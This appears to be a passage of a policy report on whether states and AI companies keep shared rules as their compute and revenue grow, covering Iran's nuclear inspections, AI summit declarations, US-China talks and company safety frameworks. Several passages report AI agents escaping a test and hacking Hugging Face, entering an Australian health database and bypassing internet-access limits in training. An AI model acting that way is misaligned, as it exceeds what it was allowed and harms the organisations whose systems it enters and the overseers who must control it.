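Iran secretly built an enrichment plant, which an opposition group revealed in 2002. In a 2015 deal, it accepted tight limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) cites an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent by June 2025. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, and about 42 kilograms of this material contain that much, so the stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The NPT doesn't limit enrichment, but it requires Iran to let inspectors account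 for the material.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, just after the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* cites a statement by four Western governments that inspectors have since visited only the power station at Bushehr. Nobody outside Iran can say how much of the uranium remains or where it is. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has also kept inspectors out of a plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025.

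Iran's case doesn't fit the claim well, because Iran cut off most inspections after its capability had fallen, when bombing had already destroyed or badly damaged its main enrichment plants. Iran, Russia and China say that inspections can fully resume only once the attacks and threats stop. The Western governments answer that no member may suspend its inspection agreement on its own. They have the stronger legal position, because neither the treaty nor the inspection agreement makes an exception for war. But after two bombing campaigns, it is hard to dismiss Iran's fear that inspectors' findings could guide another attack.

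Iran also uses inspectors' access as a bargaining tool. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Iran's conditions for ending the war include relief from sanctions and the release of frozen assets. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in November that Iran now wanted a wider political agreement before inspectors returned, whereas in 2025 the two sides had been discussing practical matters such as safety at the damaged sites.

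Iranian lawmakers have proposed leaving the NPT at least twice in 2026. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reported the first bill on 28 March, when parliament wasn't meeting because of the war. A supporter quoted in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* said the treaty had brought no benefit and had not protected Iran's nuclear sites. He asked why anyone should object when the United States had left more than 60 international bodies. The second bill followed the IAEA board's September vote to report Iran to the Security Council. According to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, 23 of the 35 members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against.

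Neither bill has passed. The Bulgarian news site Vesti reported that on 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said it would act quickly once the country's leadership decided to leave the treaty. If Iran does leave, it will have a more plausible case than North Korea had that extraordinary events endangered its interests, because two countries have bombed sites that were under IAEA inspection. It would still have to give three months' notice, and leaving would not excuse breaches it had committed as a member.

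## States with large AI resources and international AI rules

No government has made a promise about AI as demanding as Iran's promise not to build nuclear weapons, so governments have much less to break. But AI depends on compute, which only a few countries have, and well over half of the world's supply is in the United States.

### Who has the compute

Estimates of each country's share of AI computing power vary with what researchers count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 large machines built since 2019. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs and production data to work out where chips ended up. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, also from Epoch AI, estimates who bought them.

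| What researchers counted | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | about 75% | 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10%, including chips made in China | Epoch AI |
| AI compute owned by the country's companies, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5%, leaving out smuggled chips | Epoch AI |

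The 71 per cent belongs to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The EU has less than 5 per cent of the most advanced compute, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG.

China's share of the world's AI compute is the hardest to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a minimum, because little is known about the country's data centres. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries, and gives a total of 2.8 million, which it describes as accurate only to within a factor of ten. Stanford HAI's *AI Index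 Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. China would then have roughly 12 to 16 per cent, but the estimates don't all refer to the same date.

The United States has most of the compute, but that doesn't make it fully independent. Private companies own nearly all of it, and the government can direct them only as far as the law allows. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States could run its existing data centres without anyone's consent, but it couldn't replace most of the chips in them. China has a similar problem and fewer chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

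### What governments signed and refused

Britain held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Since then governments have discussed AI at three more summits and at the UN, and have opened one treaty for signature.

| Text | What it commits governments to | United States | China | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Keep discussing the risks of the most advanced AI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
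| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Work on thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Protect human rights and democracy when AI is used, once they ratify it | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | General principles, such as openness and sustainability | Refused | Signed | Refused | Signed |
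| UN resolution, August 2025 | Set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Members accepted |
| UN vote, February 2026 | Appoint the panel's members | Against | For | For | Members supported it |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary initiatives | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not agree to test a model, report an accident or delay a release. The signatories in Seoul went a little further, saying they would work out thresholds at which a model's risks should count as severe and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. The Seoul signatories that let this plan drop included the United States, which had the most compute, and Kenya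 and Chile, which had hardly any.

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table. It mainly covers what public authorities do with AI, gives each country some choice in how to deal with companies, and exempts national security. Countries that sign it are bound by its rules only after they ratify it.

About sixty countries and organisations signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. Britain said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

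The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a press summary and not an official record, reports that the EU's speaker welcomed the consensus and that the United States asked for a vote on a different resolution that day, but not on the one creating the panel. An opinion article in Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, wrongly claims that the Assembly voted to establish the panel in February 2026, with the United States one of two countries against.

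On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2 in a vote requested by the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to an expert nominated by Russia. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

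The panel reviews existing research and reports once a year, but it has no power to regulate. It is already working without American support. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test that July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

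Eight days after the vote on the panel, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation at the New Delhi summit. Mint quotes him as saying "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also welcomed a change in the summits' name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact". The next day the United States joined more than eighty other countries in endorsing the summit's declaration, which listed voluntary projects and contained no firm commitments.

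The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It exists for governments to exchange views, which the co-chairs then summarise, so there was no agreement to sign or refuse. Kratsios had already said in New Delhi that the Dialogue was one of several forums with "a general atmosphere of fear".

On 23 September 2026, France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI, including loss of human control. Kratsios told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to A News. ("Superintelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) He said American officials would make rules for Americans and other countries should do the same for their own people. The meeting was a briefing, and the United States took this position before anyone had drafted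 a proposal.

The statement also repeated an earlier position. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the president had used nearly the same words in the General Assembly the day before. A year earlier, Kratsios had told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

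### Compute and the change of president

The United States was still signing international AI texts when it already had most of the world's new compute. From 2022 to 2024, it received 60 to 63 per cent of new AI compute each year, according to Epoch AI estimates published in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. In that period it signed the Bletchley, Seoul and Council of Europe texts and sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. In December 2024 it also convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Speaking for Britain at that meeting, Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

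The United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement three weeks after Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Its share of new compute rose to about 72 per cent that year and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, so most of the increase came after this first refusal. A government can act on compute it expects to have, but President Biden's officials could also see the growth coming, because Nvidia's newest chips had reportedly sold out a year ahead by October 2024. They still convened the Security Council on AI two months later.

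The Trump administration takes a similar attitude towards international bodies in fields where chips give it no advantage. The other resolution on which it asked for a vote in August 2025 dealt with routine cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet republics, and the United States was the only country to vote against it. The administration's January 2026 order to leave 66 international bodies included those working on climate science and tropical timber. The arrival of a government that distrusts multilateral bodies explains both these decisions and the AI refusals, whereas compute can't explain the decisions outside AI.

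However, the same administration accepted the panel in August 2025 and voted against its members six months later, so a change of president doesn't explain everything. The country's compute grew in the meantime, but the administration had announced its total rejection of global governance by September, only a month after accepting the panel. Perhaps it cared little about the panel until the experts were about to start work.

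Very little of this conduct amounts to defection, because the United States had seldom been bound by shared AI rules. The closest it has come to breaking one was its vote against the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. In September 2024 all UN members, including the United States, had agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create the panel and a dialogue. The compact isn't legally binding, but it is a shared commitment, and the United States went back on it with that vote, which it was certain to lose.

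Other countries' conduct also suggests that compute isn't the main cause. Britain refused to sign in Paris despite having a small share of the world's compute. Its government too had changed since Bletchley, but the new one didn't object to international bodies in general and later supported the UN panel. Some critics suspected Britain of trying to please Washington, which the government denied. If the critics were right, Britain refused because it depended on a powerful ally, not because it could act alone. Paraguay, which isn't an AI power, joined the United States in voting against the panel's members.

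China fits the claim less well than it first appears. It has less compute than the United States and supports UN processes, as one would expect if dependence made countries cooperate. But China has the second-largest share of compute in the world, far more than Britain, and it signed in Paris. Its support for the UN also has other explanations. Developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, and China usually sides with them there. In February 2026 it urged the panel to treat help for countries with less technology as a core issue. China has also been selective, since it did not sign the Seoul statement on thresholds or the European convention.

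The first of two remaining arguments for the claim is that American officials connect their refusal of international rules with their lead in AI. Kratsios told the Security Council that, "As the leader in frontier superintelligence", the United States had acted to keep development safe, and that there was no reason to constrain it with new global structures. A government that was behind could hardly have made this argument. A large lead may therefore make refusal feel safer to a government that already dislikes international rules, even if it doesn't cause the dislike.

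The other argument, from bargaining theory, is that a rising party will put off binding agreements until it can get better terms. The American share of compute has been rising, and the United States has been putting off agreements. But the theory's prediction depends on what each side expects. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. If Chinese leaders believe this, the theory predicts that they, rather than the Americans, will want to wait. They may support UN processes now because these commit them to so little.

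### How much did the early signatures prove?

So far the evidence suggests that the change of government explains the shift in the US position better than a change in resources does. A sceptic can object that this evidence only compares what two governments said. The Bletchley and Seoul texts required almost nothing of the United States, so signing them didn't show that the Biden administration would have accepted real limits. In the same period, it tightened controls on chip exports to China without asking for any international body's approval, and it never offered to let such a body restrict American AI companies.

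This is a strong objection, and Downs and colleagues raised it about shallow treaties in general. In New Delhi, for example, a government that "totally" rejected global governance one day endorsed a global declaration the next. We can evidently infer little about its attitude to rules from its signature, and there is no obvious reason to infer more from the signatures of 2023 and 2024.

But if signing a declaration that requires nothing is poor evidence of cooperation, refusing to sign one is also poor evidence that a country has escaped a constraint. The refusals in Paris and New York reflect the Trump administration's view of international bodies. They don't show that compute freed the United States from a constraint, because the declarations had never constrained it.

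No one has offered the United States a demanding AI agreement, so nobody knows how either administration would have responded to one. Biden's officials might also have refused. The record is consistent with the idea that a country with this much compute will not accept real limits on it, whoever is president, but it doesn't test that idea.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

Two days after Kratsios addressed the Security Council, the White House announced an agreement on AI with China during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would meet by November. The agreement includes a dialogue about risks and benefits, and a channel through which each government can tell the other about incidents.

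ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, but the Chinese version refers to AI where the American one uses "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel is more practical than either step, but the governments left the difficult parts for later. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would share.

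VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents, so that it knows about them and can warn the other. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into computer systems in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

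These examples are realistic. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia did not help build or test that agent.

In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China had launched the dialogue and were setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was reporting a public speech. Bessent described most of this as still to come.

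Only China can give the United States early warning that a Chinese model has malfunctioned, however large the American lead in compute, and China needs the same from the United States. Keohane thought benefits of this kind would keep regimes going after the balance of power had changed. This mutual need also helps explain how an administration that rejects global governance could reach an agreement with its main rival. The administration obtained something it couldn't produce at home and didn't have to give any authority to an international body.

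Neither country has accepted any limit on what its companies may build. McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. The main test of those results will come when one of the two countries has an incident that embarrasses it or reveals how advanced its systems are, because it will then have a reason to keep quiet.

The agreement was also part of a larger bargain. At the same summit the two governments backed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and they had already agreed to extend their trade truce by two months. A trade dispute could therefore interrupt the AI talks, but each government can now also withhold trade concessions if the other abandons the talks.

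### Rival groupings

Both countries have tried to form groups of partner countries. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first governments to sign included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, and India signed in February, during the New Delhi summit.

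The signatories of Pax Silica say they will cooperate on investment, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive technology. They don't commit to testing models or limiting what models can do. Pax Silica thus helps its members obtain the means to build AI and doesn't compete directly with rules about how to use those means. Unlike summit declarations, it is backed by the power to refuse chips and equipment to countries that the United States and its partners don't trust. Belfield wanted to use this kind of power to enforce safety rules, but Pax Silica's members use it mainly to keep technology away from China.

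China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. It would help governments coordinate their AI strategies and standards, and China has promoted it mainly to developing countries that worry about being left behind. China presents the organisation as a supplement to the UN. Still, a body based in Shanghai would give China more influence than it has in those based in Geneva or New York, so it would suit China much as Pax Silica suits the United States.

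So far, membership of such groupings hasn't stopped governments from supporting the common institutions, though countries may still come to use the groupings to bypass them. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, Australia, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming it, although all three had signed Pax Silica two months earlier. The Republic, an American newspaper, reported that US allies in Europe and Asia had voted in favour. These allies depend on American chips and, in most cases, on American protection, but they still didn't vote with the United States. Historical evidence is also somewhat reassuring, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that organisations with more competitors don't lose members more often.

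However, these countries could easily disagree with Washington in the panel vote because they gave up nothing by supporting the panel. Disagreeing would be much harder for Japan if the United States demanded that it choose between a binding AI agreement and a supply of advanced chips.

### Countries that are building their own compute

The Gulf states, India and France could provide better evidence than the United States on whether states abandon shared rules once they can act alone, because they are acquiring compute now and signed AI summit texts before they started. Epoch AI listed their compute plans in May 2025.

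| Country | Planned site | Power when complete | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Campus in Abu Dhabi, built by the local company G42 and run with American companies | 5,000 MW | 2030 |
| India | Reliance Industries, Jamnagar | 1,000 MW | 2027 |
| France | Fluidstack campus | 1,000 MW | 2028 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | 500 MW | 2030 |

For comparison, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, used 300 MW. Plans of this size are often scaled back or delayed, and several of the dates are Epoch AI's guesses.

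None of these countries has become less willing to take part in AI diplomacy. The United Arab Emirates, India and France signed the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts. At the Paris summit, France announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI and asked other governments to sign a declaration, and in September 2026 it brought the subject of AI to the Security Council. India organised the New Delhi summit while Reliance was preparing its data centre. If the prospect of gaining compute made governments abandon shared rules, one might expect to see some sign of it by now.

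Still, there are two reasons not to rely on these cases: the texts required so little of these countries, and the new data centres won't make them independent. The data centres will run almost entirely on chips designed by American companies, and the American government can block exports of those chips. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The French campus alone is supposed to need about 500,000 chips.

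The Gulf states used to rent computing from companies abroad. They now own buildings full of chips, but those chips will be out of date within a few years, and the Gulf states depend on the United States to let them buy more. That makes them more likely to follow American wishes than to go their own way, and it may be part of why the United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined Pax Silica. India's position is a little stronger because it offers a huge market. The nuclear suppliers once changed their rules for India, and chip suppliers would also be reluctant to lose it.

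### Pooling compute

Countries that can't afford a large AI programme of their own can share one. The main example is EuroHPC, through which the EU and more than thirty countries jointly buy supercomputers. The EU paid about half the cost of LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in northern Finland, and controls half of its time. Finland and ten other countries divide the rest in proportion to what they contributed. For example, a country that provided 10 per cent of the group's half gets 5 per cent of the machine's total time.

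This resembles Intelsat's shared ownership and appeals to small countries for the same reason, which is that they get part of something they could never have built. Members have a better reason to stay than the signatories of a summit declaration do, because a country that left would lose its computing time and the others could easily exclude it.

Unlike shared satellites, a pool's computers have to be located in some country, and that country could cut off the other members. Finland could in principle do this to the other users of the LUMI supercomputer in an emergency, just as India kept vaccines made on its territory. LUMI's members accept this risk because they are close partners on many other matters. A pool that included, say, Canada, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates would have fewer such ties, so its members would probably want to spread the machines over several countries.

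Germany and France have much more money than most EuroHPC members and could leave to build publicly owned machines alone, but both have used the programme to help pay for large computers at home. Germany's JUPITER, which opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and EuroHPC covered half of its cost. Here too, a rich member has stayed because the arrangement lets it do more with its own resources. But JUPITER is small by commercial standards. Colossus had 200,000 chips six months before JUPITER opened. If the planned French campus gets its 500,000 chips, most of the compute in France will belong to companies, and the shared machines will matter mainly to universities and smaller firms.

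## AI companies and the commitments they share

Companies own or rent most of the world's AI compute, so their promises could restrain AI development more directly than a summit declaration does. Some are joint commitments, usually made to a government. Others appear in a company's own safety policy, which it writes and can change alone. A company that weakens its own policy hasn't necessarily abandoned a shared rule, but it may have if it had promised others that it would keep such a policy, as twenty companies did in 2024.

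### Four joint commitments

| Commitment | Main promise | Signed | Stayed out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Test models, protect them from theft and report on them | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta | xAI | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework, and stop if the risks stay too high | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Nobody |
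| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Detailed duties on transparency, copyright and safety | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and others | Meta; xAI signed only the safety chapter | European Commission |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft | Auditors that the companies choose |

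A company that stayed out of a commitment didn't necessarily refuse to join, because the government concerned may not have asked it to. Meta's rejection of the EU code is the clearest refusal in the table.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 pledges. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. They made eight promises, which were to last until laws covered the same matters. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

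The Seoul commitments went further. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the promise for the extreme case, which was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". However, the commitments drew on policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Signing therefore required less change from those three companies than from the others.

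Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework. The eight that haven't include all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu), France's Mistral and the American company Inflection. This is the clearest breach of a joint commitment by AI companies, and most of the companies that broke it have much less money and compute than those that kept it. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit, so it may have had little AI development left for a framework to cover.

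### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House pledges. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it did what it had promised. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

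A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, though it may still have done so. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies hadn't agreed to publish proof, and they had good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the promise to guard the weights hardly applied to them. Raustiala distinguishes complying with a rule from changing because of it, and the scores can't show what the companies would have done without the pledges.

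The ranking is a better test of the claim about independence than the average. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and several of these have far more money and compute than the other signatories. If independent resources led companies to drop their promises, these six would likely rank near the bottom. However, Apple and Nvidia, which are also extremely rich, scored lower. The ranking may partly reflect how much each company publishes, because the scores depend on reports and large companies have more staff to write them.

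*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what the twelve Seoul frameworks commit their companies to do. The researchers, from SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each from 0 to 100 per cent and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

| | Score |
|---|---|
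| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| Median company | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% |
| A company that copied the best passage on every criterion | 54% |

The score in the last row, 18 per cent against the standards of the nuclear industry, may be normal for a field this young, but a company could triple it by adopting commitments that its competitors have already published. Most of the frameworks leave the decision to pause to the company, and it is often unclear who would make it.

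This study has almost the opposite weakness to Wang's, because it measures what companies wrote and ignores what they did. A careless company with a precise document therefore scores higher than a careful one with a vague document. The authors acknowledge this, and disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. A different method can change the order considerably. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but gets only a quarter of Google DeepMind's score in an assessment by AI Lab Watch that also considers the companies' conduct. Anthropic scored highest, but for a version of its policy that it has since replaced.

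xAI shows why both words and conduct matter. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and a promise to share evaluation results. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results, and Grok 4's scores on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out.

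xAI fits the claim better than most AI companies do. It had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, built one of the world's largest AI supercomputers later that year, and then released a model without the results it had promised. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also gaining compute quickly and continued to publish such documents, so something specific to xAI must explain at least part of the difference. It was a young company trying to catch up, which is a reason to cut corners even without any new independence.

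### The EU code and Meta's refusal

The code of practice is the only one of the four commitments backed by a law. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can choose to sign the code to show that they comply, but those that don't sign must meet the same duties by other means.

The code is also more specific. One commitment in its safety chapter covers who inside a company manages the most serious risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The commitment still leaves room for argument, since the Commission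 published a report on how to interpret it.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal questions that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set, sent to developers of advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than thirty companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The news site Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and notes that a request doesn't imply wrongdoing. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

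The Commission can impose fines large enough to matter. For breaking the rules on general-purpose models, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more. A company with yearly revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. California's SB-53 also makes large developers publish safety frameworks, but it limits fines for violating them to $1 million per violation, about 13 minutes of the same company's revenue.

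Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers, went far beyond the AI Act and would hold back the development of advanced AI in Europe. Meta had signed the White House pledges and the Seoul commitments, and in 2026 it signed the White House accord. The code was the only one of the four with an outside enforcer, so Meta's choices fit Downs and colleagues' view that parties readily accept promises that nobody can enforce.

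Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's AI code and Meta did not, although all four have vast revenue and their own data centres. This doesn't fit the idea that independence leads to refusal. Unlike the other three, Meta gave away the weights of its main models at the time. This gave it less control over how people used them after release, which would have made some of the code's duties harder to meet. Meta was also in several other disputes with EU regulators. Its decision wasn't a case of abandoning a shared rule, because it had never accepted the code.

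### Safety policies that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks and the safeguards they require. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

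Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development of any model for which it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the new version dropped this commitment and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

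Both companies therefore gave competition as the reason. For example, suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs three months to build proper safeguards. It can pause to build them and still be three months ahead. With a lead of only one month, the same pause would put it two months behind, and the rival's model might reach the public first with weaker safeguards.

Under Anthropic's revised policy, a stronger position makes a pause more likely, which is the opposite of what we would expect if companies abandoned shared rules once they could act alone. But Anthropic decides what counts as a significant lead, and no outsider can hold it to a particular number of months. Competition is also a more flattering explanation than profit, so a company that simply wanted to earn more would have good reason to cite it.

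OpenAI's clause resembles Corrin's strategy in the herring example, but Corrin's retaliation costs Arden money. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because a rival has none, the public faces two risky systems instead of one, but the rival suffers no particular loss, so the clause is a poor deterrent. It could also start a chain in which each company's adjustment gives the next a reason to adjust. Stelling and colleagues see this danger in several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

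The documents support, at most, the charge that both companies gave themselves permission to break the promise they made in Seoul. The Seoul text has no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind, so a signatory that says it may continue in that situation, even without adequate safeguards, has arguably gone back on its promise. But the text also lets each company set its own thresholds, and neither policy change shows that a company built a model it should have stopped.

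### Revenue and the timing of changes

If the claim is right, companies will loosen their commitments as their own resources grow. Revenue is the easiest of these resources to match to specific dates. The figures below are annualised, meaning they scale recent sales up to a full year. They come from company statements and press reports, including a Reuters report citing a source about Anthropic.

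| Date | Change | Direction | Company's annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | Looser | Between $6 billion (2024) and $20 billion (end of 2025) |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Looser | About $14 billion |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Stricter | Over $40 billion |
| September 2026 | Anthropic promises access to outside evaluators | Stricter | Over $65 billion (July) |

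Both companies became stricter after their revenue grew further. If rising revenue caused the earlier loosening, something else must have outweighed it by the summer. The obvious candidate is the series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Four changes at two companies can't establish much. Anthropic also made a new promise about evaluators without restoring its old promise to pause.

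Revenue also overstates how independent these companies are. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors to fund much of their growth, and they rent most of their compute from larger companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so neither appears in the previous section's table of compute owners. But their suppliers haven't enforced the two companies' safety promises by making access to chips conditional on keeping them. The promises earned the companies goodwill from governments, customers and their own employees, and perhaps delayed regulation. More revenue doesn't replace that goodwill, and a company that sells AI to hospitals and banks may need more of it as it grows.

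### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some cyber evaluations that month and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

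OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved a model it had planned to release in October because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

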